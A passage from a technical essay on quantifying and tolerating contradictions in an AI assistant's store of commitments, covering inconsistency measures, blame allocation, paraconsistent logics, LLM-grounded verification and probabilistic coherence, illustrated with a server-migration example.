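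Thimm also proposes a coarser measure, which is the smallest number of consistent groups the store can be divided into, minus one. It is 1 for both versions of the migration store, since M3, M5 and M8 are consistent together and so are the rest. This roughly counts how many different stories the assistant has told, but it would still be 1 if the two stories contradicted each other on a hundred more points.

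None of these numbers depends on what a conflict is about. M4 and M5 concern where client data is kept, which may be a legal matter, but two contradictory statements about the language of the report would score the same. The numbers also don't depend on how long a conflict lasts. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (Corea, Grant and Thimm, 2022) compares two statements that contradict each other about the next step of a business process with two that contradict each other about every later step. Both pairs got the same score on six standard measures, including the repair cost and the number of conflicts.

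### Sharing out the blame

A developer who knows that the store needs two withdrawals will next want to know which statements to look at. The obvious test is to delete a statement and see how far the score falls. With the drastic measure, this test assigns no blame in the migration store, because M1 to M6 contain two separate conflicts and deleting any one statement leaves the score at 1. When the score is the number of conflicts, each of M1 to M5 gets a blame of 1, which adds up to five for only two conflicts.

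Hunter and Konieczny (2010), in *On the Measure of Conflicts*, borrow a solution from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing what a group of players earns together. The players join the group one at a time, and each gets the average amount that he adds on joining, taken over every possible order. Hunter and Konieczny treat the statements as players and the inconsistency as the earnings. For a store of n statements and an inconsistency measure I, the blame for a statement s is

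blame(s) = Σ [(c − 1)! (n − c)! / n!] × [I(C) − I(C without s)],

where the sum covers every subset C of the store that contains s, and c is the number of statements in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which s arrives immediately after the other members of C.

If I is the number of conflicts, M1, M2 and M3 each get a blame of 1/3, because the backup conflict appears when the last of them joins the store and each is last in a third of the orders. By the same reasoning, M4 and M5 get 1/2 each. M6 gets 0 because it never completes a conflict. Hunter and Konieczny prove that a statement's blame is always the sum of 1/#X over the conflicts X that contain it, so we don't need to go through the orders.

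M7 and M8 bring M1 into a second conflict of three statements, which raises its blame from 1/3 to 2/3. M2, M3, M7 and M8 have 1/3 each, and M4 and M5 still have 1/2 each. The total is 3, the number of conflicts. Shapley values always add up to the original measure, but some alternatives do not. The Banzhaf value, which averages over subsets instead of orders, would give M1, M2 and M3 1/4 each in the original store, for a total of 1.75 instead of 2. *Decomposing Inconsistencies* examines which methods of dividing a measure into shares are compatible with which methods of recombining them.

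One can also divide the repair cost among the statements. In the store of eight statements, M1 then gets 7/15 and M2, M3, M7 and M8 get 2/15 each. M1's blame is now 3.5 times that of each of these four, instead of twice. The higher ratio arguably suits a statement that belongs to every minimum-cost repair.

Blame helps decide which claim to check first, but it is not the probability that the claim is false. M1 has the most blame because two other claims depend on it, but it may be the one date the client confirmed. M4 and M5 have equal blame, although exactly one of them is false.

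Hunter and Konieczny suggest scoring a whole store by the blame on its most blamed statement, which gives 1/2 for M1 to M6 and 2/3 for M1 to M8. If blame is calculated from the drastic measure, this score can fall when a contradictory statement is added. In one of their examples, one statement affirms a claim and two others deny it, and the affirming statement gets 2/3 of the blame. Adding a second affirming statement spreads the blame evenly, at 1/4 each. The store's score falls from 2/3 to 1/4, even though the new statement contradicts two of the old ones.

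### Conditions on a good measure

Researchers have tried to choose between measures by proposing rationality postulates, which are conditions that a good measure should meet. Five of them bear on the choice here:

- **Consistency.** The score is zero if the store is consistent, and only then.
- **Monotony.** Adding a statement never lowers the score.
- **Free-formula independence.** Removing a statement that belongs to no minimal inconsistent subset, such as M6, does not change the score.
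- **Dominance.** Replacing a consistent statement with a weaker one that follows from it never raises the score.
- **Attenuation.** A larger minimal conflict scores lower than a smaller one.

All five measures in the table satisfy the first three. Each can be worked out from the list of minimal conflicts alone, so M6 has no effect, and a new statement can lengthen the list but never shorten it. The measures differ on the other two:

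| Measure | Dominance | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic measure | yes | no |
| Number of conflicts | no | no |
| Weighted number of conflicts | no | yes |
| Statements involved | no | no |
| Repair cost | yes, if the weaker statement takes the stronger one's place | no |

Hunter and Konieczny state that the number of conflicts satisfies dominance, but there are counterexamples. Suppose an assistant has said that the migration is not on Friday, that it is not on Saturday, and that neither the migration nor the audit is on Saturday. If it now says that the migration is on Friday, there is one conflict. If it makes the weaker claim that the migration is on Friday or Saturday, there are two, because this claim and the denial of Friday together conflict with each of the two statements about Saturday. The weighted number rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the number of statements involved rises from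 two to four. The assistant therefore scores worse on all three measures for hedging, but the repair cost is 1 in both cases.

The entry for the repair cost has a condition because, as Corea and colleagues note, dominance covers several cases, depending on which statements are already in the store. If the weaker statement is added to a store that already contains the stronger one, the repair cost can rise, since a repair may now have to remove both. Taken literally, the postulate rules out this increase too, but it is meant for comparing a claim with a weaker substitute.

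The case for attenuation comes from the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, each owner can reasonably expect to lose, although everyone knows that one ticket will win. These beliefs are inconsistent, but they seem much less objectionable than the same beliefs about a lottery with two tickets. The argument works better for guesses than for plans. If a manager needs ten claims about the servers to all be true, a conflict that involves all ten is no less harmful than a conflict between two, and the manager is less likely to notice it.

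The wording of this postulate also varies. Parisi and Grant require larger minimal conflicts to score strictly lower. Thimm (2016), in *On the Compliance of Rationality Postulates for Inconsistency Measures*, requires only that when two minimal conflicts score differently, the lower-scoring one must be larger. The drastic measure, the number of conflicts and the repair cost meet this weaker condition trivially, because they give every minimal conflict a score of 1.

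Free-formula independence is controversial as well. Hunter and Konieczny acknowledge that a statement can belong to no minimal conflict and still make an existing one worse. Suppose the assistant says:

- The migration is on Friday, and client data stays in the EU.
- The audit is on Friday, and client data does not stay in the EU.
- The migration and the audit are on different days.

The first two statements contradict each other about the data, so the third belongs to no minimal conflict. But the third also contradicts what the first two together say about Friday, so a developer who resolved the contradiction about the data would then find a second problem. *Revisiting Postulates for Inconsistency Measures* raises objections to several of Hunter and Konieczny's postulates, and *Basic Postulates for Inconsistency Measures* proposes a more general version of independence meant to avoid such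 cases.

Thimm checked 15 measures against 18 postulates and found that consistency was the only postulate researchers generally accepted. Some of the others are incompatible. For example, no measure can score every minimal conflict as 1 and also let the score approach zero as minimal conflicts get larger. The drastic measure satisfied 12 of the 18, and no other measure satisfied more. Thimm does not consider it meaningful, and concludes that the existing postulates cannot adequately assess a measure's quality. The postulates are still useful for finding odd behaviour, such as the penalty for hedging.

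### Transcripts of different lengths

Monotony is a sensible requirement for a single store, but it makes scores grow with the length of a transcript. As long as the assistant withdraws nothing, each new commitment can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An assistant with a repair cost of 5 after 500 commitments would look worse than one with a repair cost of 2 after 20.

Dividing the repair cost by the number of statements corrects for length but violates monotony. M1 to M5 have a repair cost of 2, or 0.40 per statement. Adding M6, a remark about the language of the report, lowers this to 0.33. Adding M7 and M8 lowers it to 0.25, even though they create a new conflict. An assistant could lower the original store's score to 0.10 by adding fourteen truisms. Parisi and Grant distinguish absolute measures, which give the total amount of inconsistency, from relative measures, which compare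 that amount with the size of the store. They consider monotony inappropriate for relative measures.

Dividing the repair cost by the number of statements still gives a ratio with a clear meaning: 0.33 means that at least a third of the assistant's statements are false. Adding true remarks lowers the share of false statements, but the user still has just as many of them to deal with. A report on an assistant should therefore give the repair cost and the number of statements along with the ratio. In a fixed test, one can also divide the repair cost by the number of questions asked. The assistant does not control this number, so padding its answers would not lower the score, which stays monotone within the test.

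Thimm shows that, under fairly natural conditions, no inconsistency score can both stay between 0 and 1 and add up sensibly. If every minimal conflict scores 1, and two stores with no statements in common score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores, then two unrelated conflicts score at least 2.

Another option is a moving window. In Thimm's simplest method for streams of statements, a program measures the inconsistency of the most recent statements and combines the result with the previous score, for example as α × new + (1 − α) × old, where α is between 0 and 1. Because the window has a fixed size, scores no longer rise just because the transcript is longer. But a conflict counts only if all its members are in the window at once. If the assistant states M1 at the start and M3 two hundred statements later, a window of a hundred statements will miss the backup conflict.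 Catching such distant conflicts is a large part of the reason for keeping a store.

### Splitting and joining statements

As Metropolitansky and Larson pointed out about extraction, claims have no natural size. Suppose one extractor stores M1 and M4 separately, and another stores them as a single entry: "The migration is on Friday, and client data stays in the EU." The two stores have the same content but different scores:

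| Measure | M1 and M4 separate | M1 and M4 joined |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conflicts | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted number of conflicts | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Statements involved | 5 | 4 |
| Repair cost | 2 | 1 |
| Highest blame | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The repair cost halves because the joined entry is in both conflicts, so withdrawing it resolves both. An assistant that put all its commitments into one sentence would never have a repair cost above 1.

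The number of conflicts does not change in this example, but it can in others. For example, the three statements about the migration, the audit and client data contain one minimal conflict. If an extractor splits each of the first two at "and", there are five statements and two minimal conflicts, one about the data and one about Friday.

Adjunction invariance is the postulate that joining two statements with "and" should never change the score. Of the measures in Thimm's survey, only the drastic measure and one that counts contradictory atoms (simple statements such as f and c) satisfy both this postulate and a related one about replacing statements with equivalent ones.

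The practical remedy is to split every statement at "and" before measuring, but other extraction choices can still change the result. For example, if an extractor drops the condition from M2, M1 is no longer part of the backup conflict, and its blame falls from 1/3 to 0.

### Computing the scores

Testing whether a set of formulas can all be true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Good solvers still handle many large examples. Measuring how inconsistent a set is is generally harder than testing whether it is inconsistent. In *Some Complexity Results on Inconsistency Measurement*, Thimm and Wallner sort measures into three classes by how hard they are to compute.

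The repair cost belongs to the easiest class. It can be computed by giving each statement a switch that turns it off, then asking a SAT solver whether turning off at most u statements lets the rest all be true. For M1 to M6, the answer is yes for u = 3, no for u = 1 and yes for u = 2, so the repair cost is 2. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so 200 statements need at most eight questions. Thimm and Wallner (2019), in *On the complexity of inconsistency measurement*, proved that each such question is NP-complete.

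Measures that need the minimal conflicts themselves are harder to compute. Deciding whether a single statement belongs to any minimal conflict can be harder than SAT, because it requires finding a suitable group of statements and showing that no possible situation makes them all true. The list of minimal conflicts can also be enormous, as with the 1,024 versions of the server conflict. In separate work, Kuhlmann and co-authors note that it is often easier to list the minimal sets of statements whose removal restores consistency, and that this list can be used to compute the same measures.

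Kuhlmann and colleagues tested three ways of computing six measures, including the repair cost. The first was brute force, and the second was a SAT-based search like the one just described. The third was answer set programming, in which the user specifies what counts as a solution and what to minimise, and a solver looks for the best solution. They allowed ten minutes per problem in the first three collections and about 83 minutes in the last two. The table gives the number of problems for which each method found the repair cost.

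| Collection | Problems | Mean number of formulas | Brute force | SAT-based | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas | 1,800 | 36 | 1,005 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Rules learned from data about animals | 1,920 | 7,506 | 0 | 770 | 1,920 |
| Argumentation problems | 326 | 989 | 23 | 164 | 157 |
| SAT competition problems | 100 | 14,254 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Puzzles and route-finding | 45 | 9,150 | 0 | 0 | 31 |

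The random sets, which have between 5 and 100 formulas, are the closest in size to a typical commitment store. The answer-set solver averaged about 0.04 seconds per set, and the SAT-based program about 2.5 seconds. The competition problems show that a solver can also fail badly, but they were written to challenge programs that only have to test for consistency.

The SAT-based program was simple. In *MaxSAT-Based Inconsistency Measurement*, Niskanen, Kuhlmann and colleagues use MaxSAT solvers, which look for a situation that makes as many statements as possible true. The number of statements left false is the repair cost, so one solver call is enough to compute it. They report that their programs clearly outperform the answer-set approach across a range of measures. Where exact computation is too slow, another option is to use learned approximations, such as those in *(Neural-Symbolic) Machine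 Learning for Inconsistency Measurement* (2025).

For a store of a few hundred formulas, computing the repair cost will probably take less time than extracting the statements. For a store in plain language, it can take much longer, because each joint test requires a call to a language model, and even twenty statements have more than a million subsets to test.

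## Reasoning with contradictions in place

While the store still contains its two conflicts, a user may ask the migration assistant what language the report will be in. The answer should be French, because no entry in the store contradicts M6. But under classical logic, the inconsistent store entails both that the report will be in French and that it will not. A developer could repair the store first, but that may require facts that nobody has yet. Alternatively, the developer could change the rules of inference so that the conflicts affect fewer conclusions in the meantime.

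In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail every statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives Niels Bohr's theory of the atom as a case where people seem to have reasoned this way. In the theory, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that the electron must radiate. Physicists did not infer from this contradiction that electrons behave in every possible way. The entry also supports using paraconsistent logic in computers, because methods for removing contradictions can miss some, and in classical logic a hidden contradiction can produce spurious answers.

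In a commitment store, "both true and false" can mean just that the assistant is committed to a statement and to its negation. Using such a logic therefore does not require accepting dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true.

### A third truth value

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979) has three truth values: true, false and both. The table shows how they combine for any statements A and B.

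| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| both | true | both | both | true |
| both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | both | true | false | both |
| false | false | true | false | false |

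"If A then B" means "not A, or B", as in classical logic. A statement holds if its value is "true" or "both true and false". A conclusion follows from a set of statements if it holds under every assignment of values that makes every statement in the set hold.

We can now make all six migration statements hold. Let c (client data stays in the EU) and f (the migration is on Friday) have the value both, let b (the backup is finished by Thursday) be false, and let d (the report will be in French) be true. Then M1, M4 and M5 have the value both. M2 is equivalent to "the migration is not on Friday, or the backup is finished by Thursday", which also has the value both because its first half does and its second half is false. M3 and M6 are true.

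"The report will not be in French" is false under this assignment, so it does not follow from the store. We can also make "the report will be in Welsh" false, so that does not follow either. M6 follows, since it holds whenever all six statements hold.

The proof of explosion fails at its last step, which uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule for inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". We can still infer "c or ¬d" from c. But when c is both true and false, and ¬d is false, "c or ¬d" and ¬c both hold while ¬d does not.

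### True, false, both and neither

The Logic of Paradox has no value for a question that the store leaves open. Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn's four-valued logic adds one. Belnap had in mind a computer that answers questions using whatever its sources have told it. Bienvenu, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Framework*, explain the values in these terms:

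| Value | What the computer has been told | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| True | only that the statement is true | The report will be in French. |
| False | only that it is false | The report will not be in French. |
| Both (a glut) | that it is true and that it is false | Client data stays in the EU. |
| Neither (a gap) | nothing either way | The report will include costs. |

The logic works out truth and falsity separately for compound statements. "A and B" is true if A and B are both at least true, and false if either is at least false. "A or B" is true if either is at least true, and false if both are at least false. "Not" swaps truth and falsity. Combining the last two examples gives "client data stays in the EU and the report will include costs". This statement is false only, because the second half is not at least true and the claim about client data has been denied.

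A developer can't find every glut by looking for simple statements that the assistant has both asserted and denied. The assistant asserts f in M1 and denies b in M3, so this search would mark f as true and b as false. That would make M2 false, even though the assistant is committed to it. For all three statements to hold, either f or b has to be both true and false, and the program can only work this out by considering the statements together. Bienvenu and colleagues note that checking whether a conclusion follows is in the same complexity class as in classical logic, so tolerating contradictions does not make the problem harder in general.

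### The contension measure

Marking every atom, or simple statement, as "both" makes any store hold, so it is more informative to count how many atoms need the mark. The contension measure, which Kuhlmann and colleagues credit to Grant and Hunter (2011), is the smallest number of atoms that must have the value both for every statement in the store to hold:

contension(K) = min #{atoms with the value both}, over all three-valued assignments that make K hold.

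For M1 to M6 the answer is 2. M4 and M5 can hold together only if c is both true and false. M1, M2 and M3 require either f or b to be both true and false as well, and one of them is enough.

The answer is still 2 when the assistant adds M7 (a Friday migration requires the new servers to be live by Thursday) and M8 (they will not be), but marking b is no longer an alternative to marking f. If f were simply true, M2 and M3 would make b both true and false, and M7 and M8 would do the same to g (the new servers are live by Thursday). With c, that makes three, so the only way to mark just two is to mark c and f. If the client has confirmed the Friday date, f has to be simply true and the count rises to 3.

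Thimm distinguishes measures based on the statements needed to produce a conflict from those based on how much of the language the conflict affects. Contension is of the second kind, and the difference shows when the wording of a store changes but its content does not:

| Store | Number of conflicts | Repair cost | Contension |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M1 to M8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| M1 to M6, with M1 and M4 joined by "and" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
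| M1 to M6, with M4 and M5 stored three times each | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Contension stays the same when an assistant packs several commitments into one sentence or an extractor stores the same claim several times. Computing it also gives a developer a list of disputed subjects, in this case the location of client data and the date of the migration.

Contension does not show which statements to examine or how many plans depend on a disputed fact. An assistant that contradicts itself once about client data scores the same as one that reverses itself on the subject every ten turns. A related measure by Besnard, which Kuhlmann and colleagues also test, counts occurrences of atoms. It is the smallest number of occurrences that must be "forgotten", meaning replaced by true or false, whichever helps restore consistency. If the store contains c three times and ¬c twice, this measure is 2, since forgetting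 c in the two denials is enough, while the contension is 1. Counting occurrences can therefore point to particular statements, but repetition again affects the score.

Dividing contension by the number of atoms gives the share of the vocabulary in dispute. This ratio has the same weakness as repair cost per statement. M7 and M8 add a conflict, but they also introduce g, so the ratio falls from 2/4 to 2/5.

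### Asking a model to verify and to refute

A language model can serve as a source for Belnap's computer. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use separate prompts to ask a model whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. They repeat each question and take the majority answer. The claim counts as true if the model can only verify it, false if it can only refute it, a glut if it can do both, and a gap if it can do neither.

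These pairs of answers are the input to a proof system for Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is related to Belnap and Dunn's logic. The program breaks compound statements into their parts by fixed rules and asks the model only about the simplest parts. It permanently stores the model's first answer about each one, because a proof would not hold if a claim's value changed partway through.

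Allen and colleagues prove that the combined system is sound (every conclusion it can prove follows in the logic) and complete (it can prove every conclusion that follows). Once the model's verdicts are fixed, they are just one of the assignments of values that the logic already allows, and a suitable set of stored verdicts could reproduce any other assignment. The proof system's existing guarantees therefore carry over. They would carry over even if a coin toss supplied the verdicts, so the theorem does not guarantee that the conclusions are true. Allen and colleagues also treat soundness and completeness separately from the truth of the conclusions, and they test the verdicts in an experiment.

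The test set contained 400 question-answer pairs from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Six models judged the answers: three larger ones (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a smaller relative of each. All six are well behind current models. The baseline asked each model for a single verdict of true or false. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers, here out of 100, and coverage is the share of questions on which the model committed to a verdict.

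| Questions | Models | Macro-F1, one verdict | Macro-F1, two questions | Coverage, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 63.3 | 69.9 | 59% |
| GPQA | smaller | 55.9 | 60.8 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 65.7 | 73.6 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 57.0 | 62.4 | 50% |

The average gain was about 6 points, but the comparison is uneven because the baseline had to answer every question, while the two-question method was scored only on those where it reached a definite verdict. If we treat macro-F1 as a rough substitute for accuracy, the larger models gave about 63 right and 37 wrong verdicts per hundred GPQA questions with the single prompt. With two prompts, they gave about 41 right and 18 wrong, and abstained on the other 41. This halves the errors but also loses a third of the correct verdicts. The comparison can't show whether the method beats letting the baseline abstain on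 its least confident answers. Coverage has to be reported with the score, since a model can also easily look consistent by abstaining. The method used about twice as many tokens as the baseline and took nearly three times as long.

About 30% of the verdicts were gluts. Allen and colleagues interpret these as contradictions in the model's knowledge that no rewording of the claim could remove. I am more cautious, because their longer refutation prompts instruct the model to build a case against the answer, and it may follow that instruction regardless of its knowledge.

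The rates also differ sharply between model families given the same prompts. On SimpleQA, the GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts 20% of the time and gaps 30% of the time. Some of this difference may come from how readily each model agrees to a request.

*Neither True nor False* (2026) provides separate evidence that a single verdict hides cases where a sentence is neither true nor false. It examines sentences such as "the cows are in the barn" when some cows are inside and some are not. Under the theories it tests, neither this sentence nor its negation is then true or false. In their written reasoning, the models identified the right conditions for truth but treated any sentence that failed to meet them as false. Suppose nine of the company's ten backups are finished. A model might label both "the backups are finished" and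 "the backups are not finished" false, and a program that stored the two verdicts would wrongly record the assistant as contradicting itself.

### The medication example

Allen and colleagues also built a demonstration with 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules wrong, such as one that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program applied the rules to the facts and inferred 712 further statements, and GPT-4o then tried both to verify and to refute each one.

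The program found 92 gluts. In this demonstration, a glut usually means that the rules support a statement and the model refutes it, whereas in the factuality test it meant that the model contradicted itself. The largest group concerned 25 opioids that were non-addictive according to the rules. Another 11 concerned the claim that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The statement that aspirin is safe for the heart was a gap on the model's side, which seems reasonable because aspirin protects some patients and causes bleeding in others.

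The demonstration shows that a program can keep reasoning with 940 statements while marking the disputed ones. It also found errors that a consistency check on the rules and facts alone could miss, because a false rule can be consistent with everything else in the collection. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on calls to the model.

The example from Allen and colleagues does not show how well the method would find errors in a real medical database. They call it deliberately artificial, and the planted errors were well known. The count of 92 gluts overstates the number of separate mistakes, because one wrong rule about benzodiazepines produced 11 of them. The collection remained satisfiable, but this is weak evidence of its quality, since marking everything as "both" would satisfy any rules and facts of this form. A comparison with classical reasoning followed by repair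 remains future work.

To use the method on a commitment store, only the prompts would have to change, to include the transcript or the backup system's records. Allen and colleagues note that a model can neither verify nor refute claims about things it has no knowledge of, such as an unexplained "compound7", and it would have no knowledge of the state of a company's backup either. With the added information, the program could infer from M1 and M2 that the backup will be finished by Thursday, and find that this conflicts with M3.

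### The inferences that are lost

Losing disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback for planning. If the migration is on Friday or Monday, and it is not on Friday, the assistant should conclude that it is on Monday. This does not follow in the Logic of Paradox, because "the migration is on Friday" might be both true and false.

Modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B, fails for the same reason. M1 and M2 no longer entail that the backup will be finished by Thursday, which is arguably right given M3. But modus ponens also fails on subjects that nobody disputes. If the assistant adds that a French report needs a translator, the store does not entail that a translator is needed, because the logic allows d to be both true and false even though nothing in the store contradicts d.

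One remedy is to assume no more contradiction than necessary. *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) presents a version of Priest's logic that does this, called minimal entailment. It uses only assignments in which the set of atoms marked "both" can't be made smaller. In the migration store, these assignments mark either c and f or c and b as "both", but never d, so the conclusion about the translator follows again.

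Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, apply the same idea as the reasoning proceeds. The program uses disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens freely, records which statements it has assumed to be free of contradiction, and withdraws a conclusion if one of these assumptions fails. It could infer from M1 and M2 that the backup will be ready, then withdraw that conclusion when M3 arrives while keeping the one about the translator. This suits a long conversation, but anyone who acted on a withdrawn conclusion has to be told about the change.

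Language models do not reliably follow any of these policies. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) gave GPT-4o premises with the same form as M1, M2 and M3 and counted stopping at the contradiction as correct. GPT-4o stopped on 56% of 800 questions. On the rest it continued to reason, often noting the conflict but still concluding B from A and "if A then B".

The correct answer in such a test depends on the logic its designers choose. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) counts "Indeterminate" as correct when the premises are inconsistent, though it acknowledges that inconsistent premises entail everything in classical logic. The prompt does not include this rule, so a model's answer may be marked wrong only because the model interpreted the label differently.

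### Marking statements as reliable

Paraconsistent logic also limits what follows from a contradiction without resolving it. A user who asks whether client data stays in the EU learns that the assistant is committed to both yes and no. This is more useful than a confident wrong answer, but it isn't enough to base a contract on.

Logics of formal inconsistency, which began with Newton da Costa's work, let a developer restore classical reasoning where it is safe. They add a symbol, ∘, that marks a statement as consistent. A and ¬A do not entail every statement until ∘A is added. In the version that Bienvenu and colleagues study, ∘A means that the information about A is reliable, and it is true only when A is neither a glut nor a gap.

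In one example, the thief was either Paula or Quinn, and both claim an alibi. Without further information, neither Paula's guilt nor Quinn's follows in the logic. If a reliable source confirms Paula's alibi, it follows that Quinn is the thief, though Quinn's alibi remains on record as a conflicting claim. With a second operator, Quinn's guilt follows from the weaker assumption that there is no information that Paula did it.

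For the migration, a developer could mark f as reliable once the client confirms the date. M1 and M2 then entail b again, and the conflict with M3 becomes a glut about the backup. But if the developer also marks b as reliable, no assignment makes M1, M2 and M3 hold, and explosion returns. Reliability marks therefore need as much care as the statements. *Positive, Negative, and Reliable Information in a First-Order Logic* (2026) records for each sentence whether there is information for it, whether there is information against it, and whether that information is reliable. A commitment store could use the same format.

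### Reasoning from consistent parts

Another approach keeps classical logic and applies it only to consistent parts of the store. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent group of statements that would become inconsistent if any other statement from the store were added. M1, M2 and M3 have three such subsets, one for each pair. The whole store has six, because each pair can be combined with either M4 or M5. All six contain M6.

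Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 that a conclusion follows if at least one maximal consistent subset entails it. A stricter rule requires every such subset to entail it. The table compares these rules with classical logic and the Logic of Paradox for M1 to M6.

| Conclusion | Classical logic | Logic of Paradox | At least one subset | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report will be in French. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
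| The report will not be in French. | yes | no | no | no |
| The backup is finished by Thursday. | yes | no | yes | no |
| The backup is not finished by Thursday. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Client data stays in the EU. | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the permissive rule, the store entails that the backup will be finished and also that it will not, but never their conjunction, because no consistent subset contains both. This rule is good for listing the positions the assistant has taken but is a poor basis for action. The strict rule is safer and still gives more than discarding every disputed statement, a policy that *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (2013) describes as very conservative. Discarding them would leave only M6, whereas the strict rule also supports the conclusion that either the migration is on Friday or the backup will not be finished by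 Thursday, because every maximal consistent subset entails it.

The number of subsets can double with each added contradiction. Twenty separate pairs of contradictory statements produce 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million, so a program usually can't list them all.

If some statements are more reliable than others, the program can use fewer subsets. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024, a reformulation of a 1992 paper) goes through the statements from most to least reliable and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If M3 is less reliable than M1 and M2, the program sets M3 aside and concludes that the backup will be finished. When the ranking is incomplete, Roos considers every complete ranking that fits it and accepts only what follows under all of them.

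Starting from the top avoids a mistake that is easy to make when resolving conflicts one at a time. Suppose an assistant has made three statements, from least to most reliable:

1. The migration is on Friday.
2. Neither the migration nor the audit is on Friday.
3. The audit is on Friday.

A program that began with the first two statements would drop the first, then drop the second because it conflicts with the third. It would lose the migration date even though it had also dropped the statement that ruled that date out. Roos's procedure keeps the third statement, rejects the second and keeps the first. It leaves the rejected statement on file, so the program can draw different conclusions if the ranking changes.

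## Grading incoherence in degrees of belief

Roos's procedure uses only the order of the statements, from most to least reliable. If a model attaches a probability to each statement, the conflict between them can come in degrees. Suppose the migration assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to M4 (client data stays in the EU) and 0.5 to M5 (it does not). Exactly one of these statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. This is a milder fault than asserting both outright.

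A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible situations yields all of them. For example, a probability of 0.7 for M4 would be coherent with 0.3 for M5.

### Sure losses and distances

The excess of 0.2 can be measured as a betting loss. Suppose there is one bet on M4 and one on M5, and each pays €1 if its claim is true and nothing otherwise. The assistant should regard €0.70 and €0.50 as fair prices, given its own probabilities. Anyone who buys both bets at those prices pays €1.20 and collects €1, so the buyer loses €0.20 wherever the data ends up. If the probabilities had added up to 0.8, the seller would have lost €0.20 instead.

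A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible situation. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

The size of the loss depends on the stakes, so a measure has to limit them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, let a bettor stake at most 1 in total and calculate the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

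profit = max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over situations s of Σ bᵢ (tᵢ(s) − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, tᵢ(s) is 1 if the event happens in situation s and 0 if not, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. Betting half of the stake against M4 and half against M5 guarantees a profit of 0.1.

They prove that this profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent pair here is 0.6 and 0.4, and each differs from the model's probability by 0.1. If the bettor may instead stake up to 1 on each event, the guaranteed profit is 0.2, the sum of the changes. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, traces this use of distance as a measure of incoherence to work by De Bona and Finger in 2015.

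The choice of distance matters more for repair than for scoring. If distance is the sum of the changes, the pairs (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally close to the original beliefs. If the changes are squared before they are added, (0.6, 0.4) is the single closest pair. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives general conditions under which there is exactly one nearest coherent assignment.

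### Knight's measure

These distances also apply to plain commitments if we assign each one a probability of 1. Someone who bought a bet on each of M1 to M6 would pay 6 and collect at most 4, because at most four of the six statements can be true together. The sure loss is 2, which equals the repair cost.

Limiting the total stake to 1 leads to a measure that Kevin Knight proposed in 2002. It is the largest number η for which some probability distribution gives every statement a probability of at least η. A consistent set scores 1, and a set containing a self-contradictory statement scores 0.

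For M1 to M6, η is 1/2. M4 and M5, the pair about client data, set this limit because they cannot both have a probability above 1/2. M1, M2 and M3 can each reach 2/3 if each of the three situations in which exactly one of them is false has a probability of 1/3, and M6 can reach 1. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 1 − η, also 1/2, against someone certain of all six statements.

A single minimal conflict of n statements scores (n − 1)/n. The ten claims about five servers therefore score 9/10, much closer to consistency than a direct contradiction, which scores 1/2. The score doesn't change when a claim is stored several times or when more conflicts of the same kind are added. Because a store with twenty separate pairs of contradictory statements still scores 1/2, Knight's measure needs to be used with a count of conflicts or a measure of how much must change to repair the store.

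### Coherence by abstention

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, show how a model can score well on coherence by avoiding commitment. They gave four small models 204 items from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in plain English. For each item they asked separately whether the premises entail a conclusion and whether they entail its negation. They took the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" to each question, p(A) and p(¬A), and calculated two scores:

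- The commitment score is p(A) + p(¬A).
- The violation score is p(A) + p(¬A) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

An item counted towards a model's coverage if one of the probabilities was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1.

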